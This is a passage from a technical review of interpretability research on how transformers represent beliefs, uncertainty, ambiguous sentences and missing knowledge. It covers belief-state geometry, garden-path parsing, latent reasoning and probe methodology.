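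η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

where η is a row of probabilities, one for each process state. T(x) is a table giving the probability of emitting symbol x while moving from one process state to another. The bottom of the fraction adds up the entries of the top, so that the new probabilities sum to 1.

The first process, Mess3, has three process states and three symbols. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and emits that state's favoured symbol with probability 0.85. A belief about which state the process is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probability for all three. Each symbol moves the point according to a fixed rule, and applying the three rules repeatedly produces a fractal, a pattern whose parts resemble the whole.

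The transformer had four layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a context of ten symbols. Shai and colleagues fed it every possible input sequence and fitted a linear regression

b ≈ W a + c

from the final layer's hidden state a to the correct belief b. The regression found a two-dimensional slice of the 64-dimensional space in which the hidden states formed the predicted fractal.

A regression with 64 inputs might find a pattern that isn't there, so the researchers ran several controls. They fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the data, and the fractal still appeared in the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the input sequences, the regression mapped all the points to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, and the regression error fell as the network's predictions improved.

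### Different beliefs with the same next-token distribution

A simpler process, which Shai and colleagues use as an illustration, shows how belief can differ from next-token prediction. The process repeats a cycle of a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who joins partway through doesn't know which position in the cycle comes next.

| Symbols seen | Belief that the next position is the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random bit | Chance that the next symbol is 1 | Chance that the symbol after that is 1 |
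|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, then 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0, then 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The next-token distribution is an even split in every row, with an entropy of 1 bit. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows the position exactly, and the remaining uncertainty about the next symbol is irreducible, as with a fair coin. After 1 and then 0, the position in the cycle determines the next symbol, but the observer doesn't know the position. A network that tracks the belief state would therefore represent these two kinds of uncertainty differently, even though they give the same next-token distribution.

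Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process called Random-Random-XOR. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer of this process can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token distribution.

The regression could not recover these beliefs from any single layer, including the final one, but it could recover them from the concatenated hidden states of all the layers. The researchers then measured the distances between the network's representations of different beliefs. Distances between the correct beliefs explained 95 per cent of the variation in these distances, while distances between the next-token distributions explained 31 per cent. For Mess3, next-token distributions accounted for the distances well, so the fractal alone would not have shown whether the network represents beliefs or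 only next-token distributions.

Shai and colleagues explain why training a network to predict the next token can lead it to represent the more distant future. Two beliefs that give the same prediction for the next symbol may give different predictions for later ones, so a network that discarded the difference would eventually make worse predictions. But the final layer at a given position only has to produce the next symbol, so the distinction can disappear before the output. This agrees with the theorem in *The Belief State Transformer* that the vector feeding the output stage need not be a belief state.

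The result also means that a probe of a single layer may fail because the information is spread over several layers. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. So a failed linear probe is weak evidence that a belief is absent.

These networks meet most of the requirements for an explicit epistemic state. Researchers can read the state, which comes in degrees, separates kinds of uncertainty, and changes with the evidence. But Shai and colleagues did not test whether altering the representations changes the predictions, and they acknowledge that they had not shown how the networks update the state.

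### How attention approximates the update

Bayes' rule works one observation at a time, with each new belief depending on the last. A transformer processes all positions in parallel, and an attention head can only add up contributions from earlier tokens. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 deal with this restriction. After the attention step, the hidden states approximately follow

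belief ≈ π + Σ [ P(state now | token s alone) − π ]

where π is the belief before seeing any symbols and the sum runs over all the tokens so far. Each token adds its own correction, calculated as if it were the only evidence. Older tokens contribute less because the process may have moved since.

This approximation adds a separate correction for each observation, so it overshoots when the observations agree, because it ignores how far the earlier ones have already moved the belief. In the lamp example, one red flash on its own moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.8, a correction of 0.3. By the time of the second flash, that correction has shrunk to 0.24. After two red flashes, the sum is 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.3 = 1.04, which is too large to be a probability, whereas the exact answer is 0.92. After red and then green, the sum is 0.5 + 0.24 − 0.3 = 0.44, close to the exact 0.42.

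In the trained transformers, the feed-forward network after attention turns this first approximation into the correct shape. Piotrowski and colleagues found one fractal in the hidden states before this step and another after it, and only the later one matched the ideal observer's beliefs. The attention weights depended almost entirely on distance and shrank with it at the rate the theory predicts.

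The theory also predicted when one attention head would not be enough. If a process tends to leave its current state at every step, evidence for a state now is evidence against it one step later, so the corrections alternate in sign. One head cannot make corrections of both signs, because attention weights cannot be negative. As predicted, a transformer with one head learned an incomplete version of the belief geometry and made worse predictions, while a transformer with two heads used one for positive corrections and the other for negative ones. This is stronger evidence than a probe result alone, since the theory predicted details of the computation as well as its result. But it covers only one family of very small processes, and Piotrowski and colleagues did not fully work out what the feed-forward step does.

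### New processes and several unknowns

A network trained on a single process could have learned update rules that work only for that process. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) generated a new hidden Markov model for every sequence and put the model's rules at the start of the sequence. There were more than 10⁴⁰ possible models, too many for the transformer to have memorised. On average, its probability for any set of outcomes was within about two percentage points of the exact answer. However, the paper describes the training target as the next observation in one place and as the belief about the process state in another. If the target was the belief, the experiment shows that a transformer can compute beliefs when trained to output them, which is a weaker result than finding that they arise from next-token prediction.

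Size is another obstacle to applying these results to language. Shai and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a complete belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested a possible solution by training a transformer on a single stream of symbols that combined five independent processes. A joint belief about every combination of their states would vary in 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 10. About 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the transformer's hidden states, and each process was represented in its own nearly independent part of the space.

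Separate beliefs are compact, but they cannot record how two unknowns are linked. Suppose "the deciding match" was either in Johannesburg in 2010 or in Rio de Janeiro in 2014. A model that stored even odds for the two cities and, separately, even odds for the two years would lose the information that Johannesburg goes with 2010. When the researchers added noise that linked the five processes, the transformers still learned separate beliefs first, then gradually added the dimensions needed to represent the links. In these processes, each belief corresponds to exactly one next-symbol distribution, so the experiment doesn't add to the evidence that transformers represent more than the next token.

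### Adding a known state to ordinary-looking text

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tried to combine the controls of these experiments with more realistic data. Jerpelea generated documents with Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, steering it at every token along one of eight sparse autoencoder directions. The directions had no obvious connection to one another, and Jerpelea arranged them in a ring. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on about 100 million tokens of this text.

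The ideal observer, who knows exactly how each direction changes Gemma's predictions, could identify the active direction 76 per cent of the time. A linear regression on the new model's hidden states did so 58 per cent of the time and explained 49 per cent of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs.

A control model learned from text in which the active direction could jump to any of the other seven. On the original documents, the regression for this control explained 41 per cent of the variation. The control had also learned to gather evidence about which direction was active, so its score isn't a baseline for a model without beliefs. Still, the comparison suggests that only about 8 percentage points came from knowing how the ring works. On tokens before the first change of direction, where knowing how the ring works doesn't help, the two models scored almost the same. Jerpelea did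 no interventions, so it is unclear whether the new model used these beliefs.

### Llama-3.2 and the bell curve

Models trained on human writing can also predict artificial processes well. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that their predictions for sequences from hidden Markov models approach those of an ideal observer as the prompt gets longer, but that researchers had not checked any proposed explanation of this against the models' internal activations.

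Sarfati and colleagues examined the internal activations of Llama-3.2-1B as it inferred the mean and spread of a normal distribution from numbers in its prompt. Its hidden states lay on curved surfaces. To study the curve for the mean, the researchers trained probes to distinguish nine means between 300 and 700. The probes were right 87 per cent of the time at the first layer and 99 per cent at the last. A probe that separated 300 from 350 worked for nearby values but got worse further along the curve, so the direction that indicates a higher mean changes with the mean.

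This curvature explains why straight-line steering made the model's predictions too broad. Sarfati and colleagues aimed for a prediction centred on 500 by moving halfway along the straight line between the average hidden states for means of 300 and 700, but that midpoint is not on the curve.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in Llama 3.1 8B with questions about days of the week. Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday moved probability through Tuesday and Wednesday. Steering in a straight line made probability jump between non-adjacent days, and sometimes gave unrelated words more probability than any single day. Because an intervention can create hidden states that ordinary text doesn't produce, a strange result doesn't necessarily mean that the model had no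 belief to change.

The slow recovery of the spread after the mean switched from 300 to 700 is harder to interpret. Sarfati and colleagues compared the model with an ideal observer who assumes that all the numbers come from one unchanging bell curve. After 1,000 numbers around 300 and 300 around 700, that observer would predict a mean of about 392 and a spread of about 196. By then, Llama had settled near the new mean of 700 and the true spread of 100. The model was therefore not applying Bayes' rule under that assumption. However, an observer who expected occasional changes might also discount the old numbers after a period of doubt.

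When the researchers switched the mean back and forth repeatedly, the model adapted faster to later switches, as expected if it had begun to infer that the source kept changing. This also shows that knowing how the numbers were generated isn't enough to determine the correct belief for a pretrained model, because that belief also depends on the model's prior assumptions about possible sources.

Some of the results also have a simpler explanation. Sarfati and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that language models predict such numbers by kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability around each number seen and adds the bumps together. A model could do this without explicitly representing the mean and spread. However, after 100 numbers, Llama's predictions looked like a smooth bell curve even though the numbers themselves did not yet clearly form one, so the model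 seems to have had a prior bias toward that shape.

### Searching for belief states in ordinary text

The small networks show that transformers can hold belief states. There is still only preliminary evidence that models trained on ordinary text do so when they read such text, mainly because researchers rarely know what the correct belief would be.

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it read short stories. After each sentence, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad or frightening the story was, among other qualities. Probes on the hidden states predicted these ratings with a typical error of about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The hidden states came from runs in which the model had read the story but not the question, so the information was present before the model was asked for a rating. Steering the hidden states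 also changed the ratings.

This is good evidence that the model keeps a running impression of a story, but a rating is not necessarily a degree of belief. A model that gives a story 5 out of 10 for sadness may be certain that the story is moderately sad. The experiment also has no independent standard for how uncertain the model should be.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for belief states in Gemma-2-9B without specifying in advance what the beliefs would be about. A sparse autoencoder had decomposed the model's hidden states at layer 20 into 16,384 latents. Levinson grouped latents with related directions and looked for groups whose activity formed a triangle or tetrahedron, as a belief about three or four possibilities would. Thirteen candidate clusters passed this geometric screening, but so did three "null" clusters of randomly grouped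 latents.

A triangle can appear even if the model has no corresponding belief, for example if three latents respond to three kinds of text and together cover a triangular region. Levinson therefore calculated mixture coordinates, which give a point's position relative to the corners, and tested whether they predicted the probabilities of 50 possible next tokens better than the best single latent. Levinson ran the test separately on points near the corners and points in the interior.

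| Result | 13 candidate clusters | 3 null clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Passed near the corners | 3 | 0 |
| Passed in the interior | 4 | 0 |
| Passed at least one test | 5 | 0 |
| Range of steering scores | 0.118 to 0.419 (8 clusters) | 0.150 to 0.358 |

According to the paper's main text, none of the three null clusters passed in the interior, and the p-value in the table is 1.00 for all three. The table's caption, according to which one passed, appears to be a mistake.

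Even so, three null clusters are too few for a firm comparison. If the five passes had been assigned at random among the 16 clusters, none would have gone to a null cluster about 29 per cent of the time. Two of the null clusters also contained 47 and 51 latents, while no candidate cluster had more than 26. A larger cluster has more latents from which to pick the best one, which makes the test harder to pass. Mixture coordinates also consist of several numbers, so they might beat any single latent simply because they combine more information. A comparison with the best two or three latents together would be stricter.

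Steering did little to separate the candidates from the null clusters. Levinson pushed the hidden states towards a chosen corner, and another language model judged whether the resulting text matched that corner's description. Most of the candidates' scores fell within the range of the null clusters.

The candidate cluster with the highest steering score, 0.419, seemed to represent grammatical person, with corners for first, second and third person. It was also the only cluster with a positive steering score that passed a prediction test, though it passed only near the corners. In the interior, where a belief state would represent uncertainty, the best single latent predicted better than the mixture. The judge also could not reliably recognise text from the second-person corner. Levinson concludes that confirming such beliefs would require collections of ordinary text with reliable labels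 for the underlying states, and no such collections existed yet.

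## Ambiguous sentences: one reading at a time or several

Researchers rarely know what a model should believe about ordinary text, but for some ambiguous sentences they know all the possible readings. In a sentence that opens "After the politician signed the bill", "the bill" is the object of "signed" if a comma comes next, and the subject of a new clause if the next word is "was". Until then, both readings are possible. Unlike with a hidden Markov model, researchers can't calculate exactly how likely each reading is, but they can shift the balance by changing one word. "After the politician rejected the bill" allows only the first reading because "rejected" needs an object, while "After the politician arrived the bill" allows only the second because "arrived" can't take one.

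Psycholinguists call the version that continues with "was" a garden-path sentence because it leads most readers to a wrong interpretation at first. Researchers can also use it to check what happens to a reading after later words rule it out.

Experiments on such sentences can provide evidence for three claims. A model may give some probability to both the comma and "was" as continuations. It may have two representations active at once, one marking "the bill" as an object and the other as a subject. Or it may represent that the input is ambiguous, with a signal that is present for "signed" but absent for "rejected" and "arrived".

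None of these guarantees the others. A model could give probability to both continuations just because both often follow similar phrases. It could represent both readings without registering that they exclude each other. It could also register that a sentence is ambiguous without working out either meaning.

### Serial and parallel processing

On a serial account of reading, people keep one interpretation and have to build another if it fails. On a parallel account, they keep several, each with a weight, and later words change the weights. The probability of the next word is then an average over readings:

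P(next word) = Σ P(next word | reading) × P(reading)

Suppose "was" has a probability of 0.001 if the bill is an object and 0.2 if it is a subject. A serial reader who has settled on the object reading gives "was" a probability of 0.001. A parallel reader who gives the object reading a weight of 0.9 and the subject reading 0.1 arrives at 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.021. Surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability, is about 10 bits for the serial reader and 5.6 bits for the parallel one.

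Low surprisal therefore looks like a sign of parallel processing, and language models have much lower surprisal on these sentences than we would expect from human reading times. "The girl fed the lamb was upset" means that the girl who was fed the lamb was upset. People take over 300 milliseconds longer to read the part starting at "was" in such sentences than in versions with "who was fed". The surprisal of GPT-2, an early language model, predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds.

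*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) tested whether the gap arises because models keep more readings than people do. The researchers used recurrent neural network grammars, which build explicit parses (descriptions of a sentence's grammatical structure) and let researchers choose how many to keep. Reducing the number from 1,000 to 1 increased the predicted delays, but they remained far smaller than the human ones, even when the researchers deleted every parse that fitted the correct reading. Low surprisal is therefore poor evidence that a model holds several readings, and researchers need to examine its hidden states.

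### Opposing latents in Pythia and Gemma

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) was the first detailed study of the mechanism. It covered two small open-weight models, Pythia-70m (about 70 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2b (about 2 billion). The researchers began with 72 sentences of three grammatical types but dropped one type because both continuations they were measuring were improbable. That left 24 sentences like the politician example and 24 like "The guitarist knew the song", which can end there or continue with "was too long".

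For each type, Hanna and Mueller looked for a circuit, meaning the set of sparse autoencoder latents with the most influence on which continuation is more probable. They estimated how much setting each latent to zero would change the difference between the two probabilities, and kept the latents with the largest effects. In Pythia, this gave 65 latents for the politician sentences and 155 for the guitarist sentences. They inspected the text that activated each latent and found that most in the early layers respond to single words, such as "the", while some in the later layers respond to subjects, objects or the ends of subordinate clauses.

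In the politician sentences, the researchers then turned the object latents off and the subject latents up at "bill", and moved the end-of-clause signal from "bill" to "signed". Pythia now gave "was" more probability than the comma, reversing its usual preference. Changing the same number of random latents did not reverse it. The opposite intervention reversed the preference in the guitarist sentences, and both results held for nearly 8,000 further sentences of each type.

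Without intervention, the ambiguous sentences activated, on average, more than half of the latents for each reading. This is evidence that the model represents both readings at once, not just that it gives probability to two continuations, because the latents are in intermediate layers and changing them changes the prediction.

Parse probes gave a similar result. Hanna and Mueller trained small networks to predict the grammatical relation between two words from Pythia's hidden states. For the verb and final noun of an ambiguous sentence, the probes gave moderate probability to both readings in every layer except the last, where they worked poorly. However, even when a sentence was unambiguous, the probes usually gave some probability to the wrong reading, though they generally favoured the right one. Some of the probability given to a second reading may therefore come from imprecision in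 the probe or the model, not from uncertainty about the sentence.

The circuits themselves are also incomplete. Faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces the full model's preference between the continuations when everything outside it is switched off:

F = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

Each term is the strength of the preference, and "nothing" means that all latents are off. The ideal value is 1, but Pythia's circuits scored 3.48 for the politician sentences and 0.20 for the guitarist sentences. Hanna and Mueller think the politician circuit scored too high because it lacks many latents that favour the object reading. Getting close to 1 would have required many hundreds of latents, too many to label by hand. The interventions show that the labelled latents matter, but we can't tell how the whole model weighs the two readings from a circuit that omits much of the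 support for one of them.

Hanna and Mueller conclude that the models represent both readings, but they leave open whether anything in the models marks the sentence as ambiguous. Subject and object latents could both be active without any further signal that they conflict.

### After the ambiguity is resolved

An epistemic state should still be available when someone asks about it later. Hanna and Mueller tested this by asking models questions about complete sentences. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", they asked "Did the boy feed the chicken?" The right answer is no, because someone fed the chicken to the boy. Pythia gave the same answer to every question, so they continued with Gemma, which was right 70.9 per cent of the time on the politician type and 83.3 per cent on the guitarist type.

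If Gemma answered questions about a sentence by using its earlier parse, the same latents should matter for continuing the sentence and for answering the questions. The two circuits shared 0.2 per cent of their latents for the politician type and none for the guitarist type. Forcing the subject and object latents up or down barely changed Gemma's accuracy. Many of the latents that mattered most for the answers were unrelated to grammar and simply promoted "Yes" or "No". For example, a latent that promotes "Yes" might be active on phrases like "Of course".

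The result suggests that these representations help predict the next word but have little role afterward. If so, they would not meet the requirement that an epistemic state persist. But Gemma's circuits had faithfulness scores of only 0.23 and 0.07, so the two tasks might share latents that the circuits left out.

The sparse autoencoders may be partly responsible too. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show in *Priors in Time* that standard autoencoders implicitly assume that the latents at one token are independent of those at earlier tokens. But in the language models they studied, the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80 per cent of the variation in a hidden state. They built an alternative that separates what the context predicts from what is new at each token. It parsed garden-path sentences correctly, while standard autoencoders had significant problems with them.

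Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested whether models keep an abandoned reading, without using autoencoders, in open-weight models with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters. Ding gave the models the sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", where "ran" rules out the reading in which the man hunted the deer. Next came the start of an unrelated sentence, "While the nurse washed the baby". Ding measured how strongly each model treated "the baby" as the object of "washed" rather than the subject of a new clause. To isolate the effect of the abandoned reading, Ding compared these results with those for versions of the first sentence that had a comma after the verb or used "slept", which cannot take an object.

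Averaged across 22 models, the abandoned reading still roughly doubled the odds of the object reading in the second sentence. This effect was about three-quarters as large as that of a first sentence in which the man really did hunt the deer. It was positive in every model and larger for sentences where the model had more strongly expected an object after the first verb. This suggests that the models store the reading with some degree of strength.

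Ding used activation patching, which replaces hidden states in one run with hidden states from another, to find where the models store it. Ding replaced the states for "the deer" with those from the version with a comma, in which the deer is already the subject. Across nine models, this removed about 63 per cent of the effect, and nearly all of it in Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Replacing the states for "ran into the woods" removed essentially none.

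The old reading can survive because each hidden state in a transformer depends only on its own token and earlier ones. "Ran" therefore cannot change the states already computed for "the deer". The model can represent the correction only at "ran" and later tokens, and Ding found that it does. The later states made the model assign a higher probability to the same structure appearing again, and this adaptation was stronger when "ran" had been more surprising.

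After "ran", the model therefore has representations of both readings at different positions. This should not count as uncertainty, because the sentence is no longer ambiguous, and an ideal observer in the belief-state experiments would have set the object reading's probability to zero. So finding both representations is not enough to show that a model treats both readings as possible.

The effect on sentence structure also seems to be separate from how the models answer questions about the sentence. They often answered yes to "Did the man hunt the deer?", but the sentences that most often led to this mistake were not the ones with the strongest effect on later structure. In the ten models that passed a check on simpler questions, the correlation between the two effects was between −0.30 and 0.15. This agrees with Hanna and Mueller's finding that Gemma uses different latents for continuing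 a sentence and answering questions about it.

Statements also continue to influence models' predictions after being corrected. Ding gave nine models pairs of statements such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." Eight of them then gave Thursday a higher probability than they did in a control where the dinner had been on Thursday.

### Invented ambiguous words

A single word can also have two meanings, but with real words it is hard to know how often each meaning appeared in a model's training data. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, solved this by inventing words. They replaced both words of an unrelated pair, such as "structure" and "marmalade", with one ambiguous word, "structalade". They also merged similar words, such as "mango" and "papaya", into "papango", which is general, like "fruit", rather than ambiguous.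 They then trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on recipes or children's stories that contained these words.

The main test used models whose training text kept half of the original words. It compared the hidden states for "This is another structalade, like the other one" with those for a version ending in "like the other marmalade". In the middle layers, the second ending moved the hidden state towards the state for a sentence that used "marmalade" throughout. The equivalent change for "papango" had almost no effect.

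The models may resolve an ambiguous word but leave a general one unresolved when nothing later depends on the difference. Regneri and colleagues also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that any shift would be hard to detect because mango and papaya are so similar. The result for "structalade" may also have a simpler explanation, because the word "marmalade" in the clarified sentence could move the hidden state by itself.

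Before clarification, the hidden state for an ambiguous word was closer to that of its more frequent meaning, as we would expect if the model weighted meanings by frequency. But one vector lying between two others does not show that the model represents both meanings separately.

Regneri and colleagues also looked for effects on the models' parameters. Adding more invented words increased the entropy of a weight matrix in the feed-forward networks of the recipe models, mostly in the middle layers, but had no significant effect in the story models. This measure describes how training changed the network. Because the weights are the same for every input, it can't show whether a particular sentence is ambiguous.

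### Asking models whether a sentence is ambiguous

In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether language models recognize ambiguity. They started with 40 ambiguous sentences and made small changes to produce a set of 1,529, of which 671 were ambiguous. For example, "The man saw the woman with the telescope" is ambiguous because either person could have the telescope. Changing "telescope" to "binoculars" keeps the ambiguity, while changing it to "book" removes it, because the man could not use a book to see her.

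The researchers asked four open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters whether each sentence was ambiguous. On grammatical ambiguities like the telescope sentence, accuracy ranged from 36 to 53 per cent. About half of the sentences were ambiguous, so guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. Gemma, which scored highest, answered yes almost every time. These models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so we can infer little from their failure about what current systems can do.

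A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a model lacks the information, because the model has to understand the question and convert what it represents into a yes or no. Karamolegkou and colleagues therefore trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama-3 and Gemma. The probes identified ambiguous sentences with at least 90 per cent accuracy at the last noun and the final punctuation mark, from about the fifth layer onwards.

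All 142 sentences used for the probes, however, were variants of the telescope sentence. A probe could therefore do well by learning which nouns name something to look through, without detecting ambiguity in general. The probes also reached 60 to 70 per cent accuracy at the first noun and verb, which come before the noun that usually determines whether the sentence is ambiguous. Some of their accuracy therefore probably comes from other regularities in the sentences or from unequal numbers of ambiguous and unambiguous cases. The researchers also suspect some memorisation, because several of the original sentences are widely available online.

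A probe or neuron would be good evidence that a model represents its input as ambiguous only if it generalised across wordings and kinds of ambiguity. One that responded to both the telescope sentence and "Who won the deciding match?", but not to unambiguous versions of either, would be a much better candidate.

### Several candidates in continuous reasoning

Some researchers have tried to build models that keep several possibilities open while they reason. In continuous reasoning, the model passes a vector to the next step instead of a single token. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes two such methods, Coconut and CODI, which insert a series of these vectors between the question and the answer. Since a vector can combine information about many tokens, it could in principle represent several candidate steps at once. Researchers call this superposition.

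A report first released in October 2025 found signs of this. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, fine-tuned pretrained models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to reason with weighted averages of token vectors. To look for superposition, they used GPT-5 to write alternative solutions to school mathematics problems. At each step, they added up the probability that the model's vector gave to the tokens of each solution. They combined these sums into a weight P(m) for each solution path m and calculated the effective number of paths:

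N = exp(−Σ P(m) ln P(m))

N is 1 when one path has all the weight and 4 when four paths share it equally. N averaged roughly 3 to 4, and on most problems it exceeded 1.7, the researchers' threshold for parallel reasoning.

This measure shows weight on several continuations, but the continuations overlap. In one problem, a farmer has 16 eggs, uses 3 and then 4, and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. One solution subtracts 3 and then 4 from 16, while another adds 3 and 4 and subtracts 7. Both use the same starting numbers and end in 18, so a vector that assigns probability to these tokens puts weight on both solutions even if the model performs only one of the calculations.

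The formula also compares the paths only with one another. If a vector gave no probability to any of four paths, they would receive equal weights and N would still be 4. Deng and colleagues show separately that the vectors do contain tokens from the reference solution, so this extreme case doesn't describe their models. But they did not remove the support for one path to see whether the answer changed. Finding several ways of reaching 18 would not show that the model represents ambiguity, because they are not different readings of the question.

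Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach reported in *The Illusion of Superposition?* (April 2026) that among the models they examined, only those trained from scratch showed signs of superposition. They tested Coconut on logic puzzles. In one, every dax is a wug and a zug, every wug is a blicket, and Rex is a dax. The model must say whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. A model reasoning in superposition should give weight to both "wug" and "zug" before reaching "blicket".

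The researchers compared accuracy with and without the continuous vectors. The models trained from scratch worked on a simplified version of the puzzles.

| Model | Accuracy with vectors | Accuracy without vectors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained then fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, pretrained then fine-tuned | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 layers, trained from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 12 layers, trained from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

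The fine-tuned models had learned a shortcut. In GPT-2, the final answer had the most weight from the first step onward, and the later vectors carried it forward. In the models trained from scratch, the correct next step had the most weight, but other possible steps kept a significant share. Removing the vectors shows that these models depended on them, but not that the models depended on the less likely candidates, because the intervention removed all the candidates together.

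Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested Soft Thinking, a method that needs no extra training. It averages token vectors, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities, and feeds the result back into the model. In QwQ-32B, a model trained for reasoning, a single token dominated the average. Replacing the average with the most likely token barely changed the hidden states (mean cosine similarity 0.996, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction).

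To find out why pretrained models commit to one token, the researchers gave Pythia-1B equal mixtures of randomly chosen token vectors. They applied the model's output step to each layer and measured the entropy of the resulting distributions. Entropy fell sharply in the last layers, regardless of how many tokens were mixed. It stayed high in a model with random weights, and it decreased gradually over pretraining. The researchers conclude that next-token training, which always rewards probability on one token, teaches the last layers to put nearly all the probability on a single token even when the input is a mixture.

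That explains the end of the computation better than the middle. Shai and colleagues' experiments showed that a network's earlier layers can represent distinctions that are absent from its next-token distribution. Next-token training also can't be the whole explanation, because some of the models trained from scratch first learned to write out their reasoning as ordinary tokens and still gave weight to several candidates after switching to continuous vectors.

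The two reports conflict only if Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' conclusion extends to every pretrained model. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did not test Deng and colleagues' method, which trains the model to match a target mixture of tokens at each step and so directly rewards spreading probability. Coconut has no such target for its vectors.

Deng and colleagues' models generally outperformed models trained to reason in writing, but that does not settle the question, because the fine-tuned GPT-2 also did so, scoring 99.0 per cent against 85.3, and it did not need its vectors. A more direct test would be to remove the vectors from Deng and colleagues' models. If accuracy fell, researchers could remove the support for one solution path at a time and check whether the model still reached the answer by another.

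## Probing hidden states for missing knowledge and ambiguity

Many of the experiments described so far used probes. Probe results are also the main evidence that a language model registers when it lacks an answer or when a question is ambiguous, so it matters what a successful probe can show.

### How a probe works and how it can mislead

To train a probe, researchers start with a set of questions or statements and a label for each, such as 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't. They run the model on every item and save its hidden state at a chosen layer and token. A linear probe turns each hidden state h into a probability:

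p = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training changes only w and b, to make the correct labels as probable as possible, and leaves the language model alone. The researchers then test the probe on items they held back.

A probe's accuracy on its training items is very weak evidence of what a hidden state encodes. A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B contains 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe trained on only a few hundred examples can almost always fit their labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. The choice of token also matters, because a hidden state after the answer can contain information about confidence that was not there before the answer.

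Even a probe that does well on held-out items may have learned the task from its training labels. The hidden state for "Lyon is in Germany" contains information about both places, so a powerful probe with enough examples could learn some geography and classify the statement as false, even if the model did not encode that it was false. The usual control is to train an identical probe on arbitrary labels. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, trained a probe on models' hidden states to pick the right answer to a factual question from up to nine candidates. On questions that the models got wrong, the probe was right 27 to 31 per cent of the time. An identical probe trained with a random candidate marked as right was correct 10 to 15 per cent of the time, close to guessing.

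This control does not rule out that a probe trained on real labels may have learned which answers are common, for instance that many of the people in the dataset are politicians, because random labels remove that pattern. Shuffling the correct answers among questions of the same type would preserve the pattern and give a stricter comparison.

A probe can also detect a correlate of the property it is meant to detect. Models answer more accurately about famous people, so a probe that detected only fame would predict many of their errors. One control is to test the correlate alone. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that a subject's Wikipedia page views separated one kind of error from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, not far below the 0.91 to 0.93 of the paper's probes. Another control is to compare only items that match on the correlate.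 When Ahdritz and colleagues trained probes to separate missing knowledge from irreducible variation, they compared tokens within a narrow band of entropy and made sure that the same preceding tokens appeared equally often in both groups.

Finally, a probe may fail on new data because it learned something peculiar to its training set, so the control is to test it on a different kind of text. For Pythia 1.4B, a small open-weight model, Ahdritz and colleagues' linear probe had an AUROC of 0.86 on Wikipedia articles, the kind of text it was trained on. The AUROC fell to 0.75 on computer code and 0.68 on European Parliament proceedings.

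### Truth probes

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues trained large language models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. According to Ahdritz and colleagues' summary, the predictions were accurate on familiar kinds of question and useful on new ones, especially for larger models. The predicted probability of a correct answer also tended to rise when the prompt included relevant hints, which suggests that the predictions didn't depend only on the topic. But the training changed the models themselves, so the results don't show how much of this information was present beforehand.

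In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell left the model unchanged and trained a probe, SAPLMA, on its hidden states for true and false statements. Burns and colleagues used no true-or-false labels and searched for a direction in the hidden states that gave each statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1.

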